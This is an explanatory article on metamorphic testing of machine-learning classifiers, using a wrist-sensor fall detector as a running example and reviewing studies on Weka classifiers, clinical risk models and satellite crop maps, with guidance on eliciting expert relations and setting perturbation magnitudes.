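# Testing a classifier's robustness to noise, dropped data and time shifts with metamorphic relations drawn from domain knowledge

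## What is a metamorphic relation, and why test a classifier with one?

A metamorphic relation is a statement of what should happen to a program's output when a tester changes its input in a specified way. Software engineers use these relations to test programs whose correct output they cannot look up, notably classifiers. A classifier takes a record, such as a few seconds of readings from a motion sensor, and returns one class from a fixed list. If adding a little noise to the readings changes the answer from "walking" to "fall", at least one of the answers is wrong, because the noise did not alter what the wearer was doing. The tester can tell this without knowing which answer is wrong.

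### Classifiers, accuracy and overfitting

The rules of such a classifier are not written by hand but derived by a training algorithm from training data, which consists of records labelled with the right class. The resulting model can assign classes to unlabelled records. Developers keep some labelled records out of training to use as test data. Accuracy is the share of these test records for which the model returns the labelled class.

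Holding records out matters because a model could score perfectly on its training data by storing it. A model overfits when it learns details of the training data that do not carry over to new data, and the usual symptom is lower accuracy on new records. Held-out accuracy reveals much of this, but in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and that tests on historical data miss some conditions of real use, such as data loss.

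Suppose a wrist sensor measures acceleration along three axes, 50 times a second. Software cuts the stream into windows of 128 samples, or 2.56 seconds, so each input to the model is 3 × 128 = 384 numbers. The model classifies each window as walking, sitting or fall. It gets 900 of 1,000 held-out labelled windows right, an accuracy of 90%. That figure doesn't show how the model would classify the same windows if the sensor were slightly noisier, if the radio link had lost five samples, or if each window had begun a tenth of a second later.

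### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is right, but often there isn't one. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable programs", many of which people write because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In machine learning, labelled data serve as the oracle, as Seca (2021) observes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, but they do not always represent the problem correctly. Labelled data are also limited. The wrist sensor, worn day and night, would produce 33,750 unlabelled windows every 24 hours.

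Saha and Kanewala (2019) note in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* that classifiers are rarely 100% accurate, so a wrong prediction does not by itself reveal a fault in the program. The 100 windows that the wrist model gets wrong might come from a programming error, too little training data, or movements that really are ambiguous.

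Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced a way round the oracle problem in a technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They objected that testers set aside every test that a program passed, although those tests still hold usable information. In one of their examples, a program finds the position of a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Asked for 25, a faulty version correctly returns 6. The tester then asks for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program fails on both because it skips an element whenever it moves into the upper half of the list. The method also works where no oracle exists. In a large road network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal the shortest distance from *b* to *a*. Chen, Cheung and Yiu added that the method generally requires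 knowledge of the problem domain.

The standard textbook example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin(x). Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for x = 1. A tester without a table of sines cannot tell whether that is correct, but can run the program again on π − 1, about 2.1416, and compare the outputs. If the second output is 0.8391, the difference is too large to be rounding error, so at least one output is wrong, though the comparison does not show which. Matching outputs would not prove the program correct, because a program that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy the identity.

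### The general form

Let *f* be the program, *x* the source input (the original input), and *T* the change. Applying *T* to *x* gives the follow-up input, *T*(*x*). The relation is a condition that *f*(*x*) and *f*(*T*(*x*)) must jointly meet, and a test runs *f* on both inputs and checks the condition. For the sine program, *T*(*x*) = π − *x* and the condition is *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). For the wrist sensor, *x* is a window, *T* might add a little noise to each of the 384 numbers, and the condition might again be equality, now between two class names, which can be compared without a label.

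In *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first two decades, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) define a metamorphic relation more broadly, as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs. This definition allows follow-up inputs to depend on the first output. For example, if the shortest route from *a* to *b* passes through *c*, the distances from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b* must add up to the length of that route. A condition on a single input, such as −1 ≤ sin(*x*) ≤ 1, does not qualify because there is no second output to compare.

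The condition can also be something other than equality. For example, if a database query asks for records that meet any of several criteria and a tester deletes one criterion, the new results should be a subset of the original ones. For classifiers, a must-hold relation requires the class to stay the same, a must-change relation requires it to change, and a directional relation concerns how a score moves.

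### Retraining, or changing the input of a finished model

In machine learning there are two programs to test, the training algorithm and the model it produces. Colonval and Bouquet, in *New convex-based metamorphic relations and large-scale machine learning model evaluation*, distinguish them because a defect in the training algorithm is likely to spoil all future training runs, while a defect in a model means only that model fails to behave as expected. To test the training algorithm, an engineer changes the training data, trains again and compares the predictions of the old and new models. To test a finished model, the engineer changes only the input record.

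Papers use the term "metamorphic relation" differently. Seca describes metamorphic relations for machine learning only as changes to the training data followed by retraining. *TestifAI* (2026) instead treats each perturbation of a trained model's input, such as rotating an image, as an instance of a metamorphic relation. It defines a robustness score as the fraction of a labelled test set that the model still classifies correctly under the perturbation.

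Which relations hold depends on whether the test changes the training data as well as the new record, or only the new record. For example, *k*-nearest neighbours finds the *k* training samples closest to a new record and returns the most common class among them. Doubling every number in both the training data and the new record doubles all the distances, so the nearest neighbours are the same and the class stays the same. If only the new record is doubled, it moves relative to the training samples, and its class may legitimately change. A window of walking data with doubled accelerations, for instance, describes a much more violent movement than walking. Robustness tests for noise, dropped samples and time shifts change only the input of a finished model, so relations proved for retraining do not automatically apply to them.

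### The first relations for classifiers

The best-known early work on classifiers tested training algorithms. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010), which extended a 2009 conference paper, examined the *k*-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes programs in version 3.5.7 of Weka, a popular open-source machine learning package. Naive Bayes estimates the probability of each class from a record's attribute values, assuming that the attributes are independent of one another within a class. Xie and colleagues randomly generated training sets with four attributes, values from 1 to 20 and three classes, plus one record to classify. They avoided real data because well-behaved data may fail to trigger faults.

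They wrote down eleven relations and asked whether a correct implementation of the algorithm must satisfy each one. If it must, they treated the relation as a necessary property and any violation as proof of a defect. Otherwise, the relation could still describe what users expect, and a violation of that expectation might or might not be a bug. All eleven require the predicted class to stay the same, except that when the classes are renamed, the prediction must use the new name.

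| Change to the training data and, where it applies, the record | *k*-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one linear function to attribute values | necessary | necessary |
| Rename the classes by permuting their labels | expected | necessary |
| Reorder the attributes | necessary | necessary |
| Add an attribute unrelated to the class | necessary | necessary |
| Add an attribute tied to the predicted class | expected | necessary |
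| Add the record, with its predicted class, to the training data | necessary | expected |
| Duplicate the samples of the predicted class | necessary | necessary |
| Duplicate samples of other classes under new labels | expected | necessary |
| Give some samples of other classes new labels | necessary | expected |
| Remove one whole class other than the predicted one | expected | necessary |
| Remove some samples of other classes | expected | expected |

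Removing a class shows how a reasonable-looking relation can fail in a correct program. Suppose *k* is 7 and a window's nearest neighbours are three walking samples, two sitting and two falls, so the program predicts walking. If every sitting sample is deleted, the next two nearest samples take their place. If both are falls, the prediction changes to fall, by four votes to three. When *k* is fixed at 1, all five relations that were expected but not necessary for this method become necessary, so whether a relation is necessary can depend on a setting as well as on the algorithm.

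Xie and colleagues found no violation of a necessary property in Weka's *k*-nearest neighbours program. Four expected relations failed, mostly because the program resolves a tie by taking whichever class comes first in its list, so renaming the classes can change the answer. Weka's naive Bayes program did worse. It rounded attribute values to multiples of the average gap between them, and for the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10 that gap is 2.67, which is coarse enough to alter predictions. It also added one to the count of every class, so in a training set of eight samples with six possible classes, a class with no samples received a probability of 1/14, about 7%.

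Xie and colleagues attributed violations of necessary properties to both the rounding and the added count. The rounding is hard to defend. The added count is more debatable because it is a deliberate and common form of smoothing, so whether it is a bug depends on which version of naive Bayes the programmer meant to implement.

They then seeded the code with faults by making small automatic edits, such as swapping one operator for another. The relations exposed 19 of 24 faulty versions of *k*-nearest neighbours and 20 of 26 of naive Bayes. In a larger trial, Saha and Kanewala ran the same relations against 709 faulty versions of the same *k*-nearest neighbours program and caught only 105, or 14.8%. They attribute the drop to the narrow selection of edits in the earlier experiment. Passing every relation is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

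Another result from Xie and colleagues is a more reliable reason to look beyond accuracy. In one faulty version of the program, the distance calculation overwrote its running total instead of adding to it, so only the last attribute counted. On simulated data with well-separated classes, this version misclassified 1.55% of held-out samples, against 0.06% for the correct program. A developer who saw accuracy above 98% would have had little reason to look for a bug, but six of the eleven metamorphic relations revealed it.

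### Why robustness relations are usually expectations

The original definition, which admits only necessary properties, is still in use. For example, the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a violation as an indication of a fault. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues describe how the concept widened after the Weka study to include properties that users expect. They connect the two uses to the distinction in software engineering between verification ("building the product right") and validation ("building the right product").

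Relations about noise, lost samples and time shifts mostly belong to validation. No common training algorithm guarantees that a slightly noisier window will keep its class. A model with more than one class divides the possible inputs into regions, and a tiny change can push a window near a border into another region even if every line of code is correct. There are exceptions. If the wrist model's software first subtracts the mean of each axis, then adding a constant to one axis must not change the class (rounding aside), and a violation would point to a bug. No such guarantee exists for noise, so people who know the sensor and its use have to supply the requirement that the class stay the same. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) drew on discussions with domain experts to choose the changes for its time-series classifier: random noise, a slow linear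 drift that imitates a degrading sensor, a change of amplitude, and missing data of the kind that communication problems cause.

If the expert was right about what the model's purpose requires, a violation of such a relation means that the model does not suit that purpose. *From Principles to Practice* tested a model for satellite image series against four relations, with 5,000 pairs of inputs for each. One relation was that the model's output should move consistently in one direction as a standard vegetation index changes. The model violated this relation in 47.2% of cases, even though its aggregate accuracy remained strong. The remedy for this relation was a fixed constraint on the model's output, which makes the final answers conform without changing what the model has learned.

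## How is expert knowledge turned into a relation that can be tested?

Experts rarely describe a sensor in terms that a program can check. An engineer who maintains the wrist sensor might say that the radio sometimes loses a bit of data but the wearer's movement is still clear. To turn this remark into a test, someone has to decide how much data to drop, which movements to include, and what the model should return. *Exploring Metamorphic Testing for SLFs With User Interactions* (Stang, Seidel and colleagues, 2024) deals with car functions that learn a driver's habits, such as seat heating. It lists the properties such a function should have and derives nine relations, which cover new habits, seasons, outliers and sensor noise, among other things. To apply the noise relation, "functionality with measurement noise", a tester still has to decide how much noise to add and what counts as functioning.

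### Questions for the expert

The engineer starts the interview by asking which processes alter the recording but not the thing recorded. For the wrist sensor, the answers might include electrical noise, lost radio packets, and windows that begin slightly early or late. Each suggests a must-hold relation, because the wearer's movement is the same either way. The engineer then asks which changes in the recording would mean that the movement had changed. For example, if the readings are flat for a whole window, the wearer isn't walking. These answers lead to must-change or directional relations.

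A must-hold relation requires more than an unchanged movement. With enough noise, a window recorded while the wearer was walking no longer shows walking, and nobody could reasonably expect a classifier to recover the class. The expert therefore also has to limit the magnitude of the perturbation to the range in which a competent observer could still recognize the movement.

The most useful follow-up question is probably "when would that be wrong?" It works best with people who know different parts of the system. A radio engineer knows that losses usually last a tenth of a second or less, and a physiotherapist knows that the impact of a fall can be about as short. Somebody has to combine the two facts to see that a harmless-looking gap could erase the one part of the record that distinguishes a fall.

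### Must-hold, must-change and directional relations

Let *f*(*x*) again be the class that the model returns for the source input *x*, and *T*(*x*) the follow-up input. Most classifiers also compute a score for each class, often between 0 and 1, and return the class with the highest score. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of one class of interest, such as "fall", and ε a small tolerance. For every source input that meets the prerequisite, and every change within the validity range, the relations are:

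| Kind | Condition | Example for the wrist sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Must-hold | *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) | A walking window that loses a few samples is still walking |
| Must-change | *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*) | A walking window with every reading replaced by constant gravity is no longer walking |
| Directional | *s*(*T*(*x*)) ≥ *s*(*x*) − ε | A harder impact in a fall window does not lower the score for "fall" |

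If the expert knows what the new class should be, the must-change condition can be tightened to require that class. A wrist sensor that measures only constant gravity for 2.56 seconds is at rest, so of the three available classes the model should return "sitting". Returning "fall" would be wrong but would still satisfy the weaker condition, which only requires the class to change.

Must-change relations are needed because a model can pass every must-hold relation while ignoring its input, for example by returning "sitting" for every window.

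Directional relations suit cases where the expert knows which way the output should move but not how far, and they don't test the size of the change. *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports such tests on models that predict river flow. In some cases every model passed, but their predictions still differed in how strongly the river would respond.

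### A complete specification

The table below turns the engineer's remark about the radio into a test. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Question that fills it | Entry for the wrist sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Change | What happens to the numbers? | The radio loses a run of consecutive samples on all three axes, and the receiving software repeats the last good reading |
| Magnitude | How much, in a unit you can judge? | 5 samples, or 0.1 seconds |
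| Validity range | For which records or amounts would your claim be false? | Walking and sitting windows with gaps of up to 5 samples; fall windows only if the gap misses the impact |
| Prerequisite | Which source inputs should not count? | Windows that the model already misclassifies, and windows that already contain a gap |
| Expected output | What should the model return? | The same class as for the source input |
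| Tolerance | How much departure is acceptable? | None in a single test, because two class names either match or differ; a violation rate of at most 1% overall |

Suppose a correctly classified walking window loses samples 61 to 65. The software fills the gap by repeating sample 60 five times on each axis, which replaces 15 of the window's 384 numbers. The test passes if the model still returns "walking" and fails if it returns "fall". In a fall window with the impact at samples 62 to 64, the same gap removes the evidence of the fall, so the test is invalid whatever the model returns.

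An expert also has to judge whether the 1% limit is tolerable, because that depends on what happens when the device reports a fall. The sensor produces 33,750 windows a day. If every window had a gap, a violation rate of 1% would mean about 340 changed answers a day. If one window in a hundred had a gap, it would mean three or four.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, use a similar but longer form called an MR card. They test models that imitate computationally intensive simulations of fluid flow. Before accepting a relation, they ask what justifies it, exactly what changes, whether the changed case still makes physical sense, whether the model's outputs allow the comparison, where the tolerance comes from, and what a violation could and could not mean. They then keep the relation, keep it only as a stress test, reject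 it, or defer it until they have more evidence.

One example is a fluid flowing past a cylinder. If an engineer flips the channel top to bottom, the predicted flow should flip as well. In the data used, however, the cylinder sits 7.2 mm off centre and the grid of points is not symmetric, so the flipped case has no exact counterpart on the grid, and the relation serves only as a stress test. On an artificial symmetric grid the relation is exact, and the model failed all 18 tests (six trained versions on three inputs each). Those failures count against the model, whereas failures on the original grid could be due to the asymmetry.

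Li and colleagues also wanted to test that fluid neither appears nor vanishes. They deferred this relation because the reference simulation itself showed a noticeable imbalance when they measured it on the coarse grid, so no tolerance could separate the model's errors from measurement errors. Testers can take the same precaution for sensor data with little effort by checking a relation on records whose answers are already known before they run it on a model.

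### A clinical pilot based on published guidelines

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, apply directional relations to medical risk scores. Developers usually judge such models by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A model can rank patients well on average and still lower a patient's score when a vital sign gets worse. To detect this, Wu and colleagues require *f*(*T*(*x*)) ≥ *f*(*x*) − ε for changes that should raise the risk, where *f* is now the predicted risk and ε is 0.01. They reverse the inequality for changes that should lower the risk. If a change should make no difference, the two risks must be within 0.05 of each other.

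They wrote twelve relations for patients in intensive care:

| Predicted event | Change to the patient's record | Expected risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Age up by 10 years | Not lower | APACHE II |
| Death in hospital | Organ-failure score (SOFA) up by 2 points | Not lower | Sepsis-3 |
| Death in hospital | Blood lactate above 4 mmol/L | Not lower | Surviving Sepsis Campaign |
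| Death in hospital | Type of intensive-care unit swapped | Same | Consensus |
| Deterioration | Blood oxygen saturation down by 5% | Not lower | Pulse oximetry guideline |
| Deterioration | Breathing rate above 25 per minute | Not lower | Surviving Sepsis Campaign |
| Deterioration | Coma score down by 3 points | Not lower | APACHE II |
| Deterioration | Mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg | Not lower | Surviving Sepsis Campaign |
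| Onset of sepsis | Heart rate up and systolic pressure down | Not lower | Sepsis-3 |
| Onset of sepsis | Temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C | Not lower | Sepsis-3 |
| Onset of sepsis | Infection together with organ dysfunction | Not lower | Sepsis-3 |
| Onset of sepsis | Race or ethnicity field changed | Same | Review of ethics in medical machine learning |

The medical knowledge came mostly from published guidelines and scoring systems. Wu and colleagues planned to have two or three intensive-care physicians review each relation, and to revise or drop any with less than 80% agreement, but no clinician had yet reviewed them. Some entries also need more detail. For example, "Lactate above 4" sets a threshold for the final value but not the size of the rise, so it covers both a rise from 3.9 to 4.1 and a rise from 1 to 10.

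The pilot did not use these twelve relations. It used five similar ones on a smaller public data set of 303 heart patients from Cleveland, with 13 measurements each. Wu and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) and a small neural network on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 61. These are the violation rates:

| Change | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
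|---|---|---|---|
| Age up by 5 years | 0.0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure up by 15 mmHg | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol up by 30 mg/dl | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression up by 1.0 | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| AUROC, for comparison | 0.871 | 0.900 | 0.849 |

The abstract gives the range as 27–87%, which leaves out the 0% for age. The logistic regression figures are also weaker evidence than they look. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a fixed coefficient, so the coefficient's sign determines whether increasing that measurement raises or lowers the prediction for every patient. The rates for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression reflect three negative coefficients, and they stay below 100% only because a drop of less than 0.01 counts as a pass.

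All three models usually predicted a lower risk of heart disease as ST depression increased, which is odd because ST depression is a change in the electrocardiogram that can indicate poor blood supply to the heart. The labels may have been reversed. Wu and colleagues report that 54.5% of the patients had heart disease, whereas the data set's original documentation lists 139 patients with it (45.9%) and 164 without. Copies with the two classes reversed are in circulation. If the pilot used one of them, its models were predicting the absence of heart disease. AUROC could not have revealed this, because it stays the same when the labels are reversed in both the training and the test data. In that case, the relations would have found a serious error, but not the one Wu and colleagues describe.

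Requiring the same score for men and women is also a problem because sex is an established risk factor for heart disease, and a model that uses it may be medically correct. This relation is a fairness policy, and a specification should record it as one.

Wu and colleagues also planted a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007. They report that the violation rate shifted by 31 to 67 percentage points, but the rate for the faulty models was 0% only because no test ran. Their plausibility filter excludes pressures below 80 mmHg. Adding 15 to a reversed reading of −130 gives −115, so the filter rejected all 61 patients. An ordinary range check on the inputs would have found the same fault.

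### Four relations for satellite crop maps

The crop study in *From Principles to Practice* is closer to sensor data, because its input is a series of satellite images of the same fields over a growing season. The model assigns each place to one of nine crop classes. The four relations and their violation rates before any correction were:

| Relation | Definition | Baseline violation rate |
|---|---|---|
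| Phenological consistency | Shifting the image dates by 7 days either way leaves predictions stable | 18.3% |
| Spectral invariance | A uniform offset of 5% either way in all colour bands leaves the majority class unchanged | 21.4% |
| Parcel coherence | Adjacent pixels in the same verified land parcel receive consistent labels | 9.1% |
| NDVI monotonicity | A parcel with a sustained high vegetation index (NDVI) all season is never classified as bare soil | 47.2% |

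The first two are must-hold relations with clear magnitudes. The reason given for the date shift is that a crop's growth stage does not change within a week. That is doubtful around harvest, but the relation depends only on the weaker claim that the type of crop, such as wheat, stays the same over that week.

The other two relations specify no change to an input. Parcel coherence compares neighbouring pixels within one image. NDVI monotonicity forbids one output for one type of parcel, although its name suggests a score that moves in one direction. A tester can check it with a single run, so it is not a metamorphic relation under Chen and colleagues' definition. It is also unclear what counts as a violation, since the nine classes include "other/fallow" but no "bare soil".

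The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8% after the researchers made two changes. For the date and colour relations, they retrained the model on altered examples of the kind it had failed. For the vegetation relation, they applied the fixed output rule mentioned earlier. The overall baseline is roughly the average of the four relations' rates, so if the rule reduced the vegetation rate from 47.2% to zero and the other three rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be (18.3 + 21.4 + 9.1) / 4 = 12.2%. The rule alone could therefore account for more than half of the improvement.

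The violation rate was between 3.5% and 4.0% over five training runs. An otherwise identical system without the corrections that followed from the tests had a violation rate of 23.6%. The corrections lowered the mean IoU, a measure of how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones, from 0.828 to 0.819.

The researchers set the acceptance threshold at 10% and described it as one quarter of the mean baseline rate. That rate was 24.1%, and a quarter of it is 6.0%, so either the figure or the description is wrong. The final rate of 3.8% is below both limits. But the researchers treated parcel coherence, which started at 9.1%, as passing and left it out of the corrections, though it would have failed under a 6% limit.

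A relation needs a validity range because unusual conditions, such as drought, can break its assumptions. The researchers trained the model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023, when drought affected much of Western Europe. The violation rate rose to 11.4% because stressed crops no longer followed the usual vegetation pattern. Recalculating the vegetation limits from the 2023 images reduced the rate to 5.1% without retraining the model, so part of the apparent failure came from the relation. However, a team that recalculates its limits whenever a model fails can hide almost any failure.

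The same method reduced violations from 21.8% to 5.2% in a model that maps flood risk around Chelmsford in England. Most of the original violations were inconsistent labels for neighbouring pixels where town meets countryside, and the researchers removed many of them by smoothing the output. Flood risk may change at such a boundary, so some of those violations could have been correct predictions. The paper's conclusion also describes a different project, on predicting when machines will need maintenance, which is a more basic reason to read the paper carefully.

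### How good are people at finding relations?

The best controlled evidence is encouraging but comes from easier problems. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues gave three hours of training to computing students who had never used metamorphic testing. The students then had 90 minutes per program to write relations for one or two of five Java programs. On average they found between two and six relations per program. They wrote few invalid relations, at most three distinct ones for any program, and the trainers could usually spot these in under a minute.

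Liu and colleagues then planted 4,733 faults, one at a time. They compared the students' relations with random tests that reveal a fault only when the program crashes, and with random tests checked against a correct version of the program. Depending on the program, three to six arbitrarily chosen relations closed 90% of the gap between these two benchmarks. A single student's relations did so in 30 of 51 cases, and on average three students were enough for every program. Relations that differed from one another generally worked better than similar ones. The students also found three real faults.

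These programs performed tasks such as matrix multiplication, and each had a clear specification against which a trainer could check a proposed relation. There is no such specification for whether a 0.1-second gap in sensor data hides a fall. The study supports asking several people and choosing varied relations, but its low error rate may therefore not carry over to sensors.

Duque Torres (2025), in *Classifying, Constraining and Ranking Metamorphic Relations*, ran relations on many inputs and found that they often held for some and failed for others. Earlier researchers had labelled by hand which relations apply to which program, and some of those labels were wrong. In an industrial case, one handcrafted relation required a program's result to stay the same when its input data were rotated. Most violations changed the program's error measure by less than 1%, and experts considered them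 insignificant, so the relation needed an explicit tolerance.

False alarms are also common in language tasks. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that three researchers examined 967 reported violations by hand and judged that on average 62% were real faults. Some of the false alarms arose because a question had more than one correct answer.

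### Patterns and automatic derivation

Testers can derive new relations from a metamorphic relation pattern, which is a template that covers many relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) distinguishes patterns for the change to the input from patterns for the expected output. For sensors, a useful template might be "add a disturbance that this device is known to produce, and expect the same class". Noise and drift would be two instances. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) uses a catalogue of patterns from 2019 as prompts for people who test search and database systems. The method depends on human observation, and automating it remains future work.

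*NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach and derives the patterns mathematically. It starts with a description of the mathematical structure that a family of programs shares, divided into eight types such as symmetry, order and time reversal. An algorithm then produces the patterns that follow from it. Domain experts must still supply the description, and the algorithm cannot derive every relation that fits it, including two known ones from nuclear reactor safety. For a wrist sensor, an order relation might be that harder impacts should not lower the fall score, but algebra would not show how many samples can be lost before a fall becomes unrecognizable.

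Language models can propose relations too. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024), three practitioners reviewed 64 relations written by ChatGPT and found 49 (77%) understandable. This is little evidence that the relations were true. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* points out that language models also produce relations that sound plausible but are invalid, so the effort saved in writing relations may go into checking them.

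### Checking the expert's claim

An expert's intuition may be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes this as a perennial weakness of metamorphic testing, because people guess relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them, and so cannot be sure they are valid. Mathematical optimization, the paper's field, is a rare exception because theory supplies relations with proofs. For sensors, the evidence that a relation is valid has to come from records.

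The most direct way to check whether an artificial change is realistic is to compare it with real pairs of recordings. If the wrist sensor has its own memory, an engineer can compare the complete stored record with the version that arrived by radio. Both describe the same movement, so the engineer can see what data was really lost and whether the artificial change imitates those losses. Real gaps might last longer than 0.1 seconds or occur more often during violent movement, when the arm blocks the signal. Wearing a new and an old sensor side by side would provide similar pairs for noise.

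Directional claims are harder to check this way. Wu and colleagues plan to test theirs by looking for the expected correlations in hospital records they have set aside. But each relation describes changing one measurement in a single patient, whereas the correlations are across different patients. Patients with the worst readings may also have received the most treatment, which could hide or reverse the expected trend. Comparing otherwise similar patients would help, but it cannot remove every such difference.

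When no real pairs exist, experts can label the records blind. For example, an engineer could take 200 windows and add a changed copy and an unchanged copy of each. Two or more experts would then classify all 600 in random order, without knowing which are which. The unchanged copies are essential because experts do not always agree with themselves or one another. *In Defense of Metrics* reports significant inconsistency in the judgements of 622 experts who compared more than 14,000 pairs of hydrographs, which are graphs of river flow over time.

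If the experts give the unchanged copy the same class as the original 97% of the time, and the changed copy 96% of the time, the change made no detectable difference. With 200 windows, the margin of error on that comparison is about 4 percentage points. If agreement on the changed copies drops to 85%, the magnitude of the change is too large or the validity range is too wide. Confirming that a violation rate is small takes more labelling. If no expert changed an answer in 200 pairs, the true rate of change would probably be below 1.5%, and it would take about 300 such pairs to support the 1% limit in the specification above.

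Experts who label records blind can also miss information in them, because raw acceleration traces are hard for people to read. A classifier might correctly recognize a fall that an expert can't see in the graph. In that case the recorded movement, confirmed by video for example, is a better guide than the expert's label.

The engineer should run whichever check they choose before seeing the model's results, because knowing the results makes it tempting to narrow the validity range to the inputs on which the model passed.

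## How small should a small change be, and how large a large one?

Suppose the wrist sensor's radio loses a run of samples from a walking window. If it loses 5 of the 128 samples, any competent observer can still recognize walking. If it loses all 128, nobody can. Somewhere in between, experts who look at the same trace disagree, so the tester has no agreed answer to compare with the model's. The magnitude *m* of a change therefore falls into one of three zones, separated by a lower border *a* and an upper border *b*:

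| Magnitude | Requirement | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| *m* ≤ *a* | The class stays the same | Counts a changed class as a violation |
| *a* < *m* < *b* | None | Records the result without a verdict |
| *m* ≥ *b* | The class changes | Counts an unchanged class as a violation |

The limits for small and large changes depend on the kind of change and the kind of record. Some changes never become large enough to alter the correct label. In a recording of an hour's steady walk, for example, a window that starts ten minutes later still shows walking.

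### Placing the two borders

A sensor's data sheet gives how far its readings may be off when it works properly. A model that fails within this tolerance would fail on working sensors, so the must-hold zone should normally extend at least that far. Fault logs show the size of other disturbances in use, such as gaps in the data. Suppose a month of logs from the receiver shows that 95% of gaps lasted at most 5 samples, 99% at most 10, and the longest 90. Tests with gaps of 5 and 10 samples would then cover nearly all the gaps that occur, and a failure at 60 would affect few windows.

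Neither source shows that the class is still recognizable. If one gap in twenty were long enough to hide a fall, the classifier could not recover the lost data, whatever was required of it, and the radio would need to be improved instead.

Repeated recordings also show how much variation a classifier has to tolerate. Ten walks down the same corridor should all be labelled "walking", so if the peak acceleration varies by 15% from walk to walk, scaling a window by 5% should not change its class. This reasoning applies only to changes of the same kind as the recorded differences. Two walks can differ greatly sample by sample just because the steps fall at different moments, but that does not justify adding random noise of the same total size.

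The unit matters for the same reason. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* expresses magnitudes as percentages, such as noise relative to the signal's amplitude and loss relative to the number of data points. Losing 4% of a wrist-sensor window could mean losing five scattered samples, which neighbouring readings largely replace, or five consecutive ones, which might contain the whole impact of a fall.

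The engineer then tests the borders that these sources suggest by repeating the previous section's blind-labelling experiment at several magnitudes. The lower border is the largest magnitude at which experts recognize the original class about as often as in unchanged copies. The upper border is the smallest magnitude at which hardly any experts, say 5%, recognize it.

The middle zone can be wide for handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images of digits to look like other digits and had 40 people label them. A label counted only if at least 70% of the raters agreed. All raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images. Of 100 images with a few altered pixels, 55 received a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no consensus. These figures add up to 107, so at least one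 is wrong, but if the first two are right, 11 images had no agreed label.

### Sweeping the magnitude

To find out where a model breaks, the tester applies the same change at increasing magnitudes and calculates the share of predictions preserved:

*P*(*m*) = (number of source inputs for which *f*(*T*ₘ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of source inputs)

Here *T*ₘ is the change at magnitude *m*. *P*(0) is 100% for any model that gives the same answer to the same input. It should stay close to 100% up to the lower border and be close to zero beyond the upper one. The table gives made-up results for two models on walking windows:

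| Samples lost | Seconds | Experts who still see walking | Zone | Model A: *P*(*m*) | Model B: *P*(*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | Unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 97% | Must hold | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 96% | Must hold | 93% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 85% | No verdict | 71% | 100% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 52% | No verdict | 48% | 99% |
| 90 | 1.8 | 19% | No verdict | 22% | 98% |
| 120 | 2.4 | 3% | Must change | 4% | 97% |

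On a graph of *P*(*m*) against *m*, the breaking point is where the curve first drops below the required level. If violations are limited to 1%, Model A breaks somewhere between 5 and 10 samples, where experts still have no difficulty. Tests at 6, 7, 8 and 9 samples would locate the point. Model A's drop to 48% at 60 samples is not a fault, because the experts are just as divided there.

The last row gives reason to doubt Model B's apparent robustness in the earlier rows, because the model still returns "walking" for 97% of the windows when only 8 of the 128 samples are left.

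Each longer gap should contain the shorter one, because otherwise a drop in the curve might come from the gap's position instead of its length. The tester should also plot each class separately. If falls make up 2% of the windows, a model could stop detecting falls entirely and *P*(*m*) would drop by only two percentage points.

### Excessive invariance

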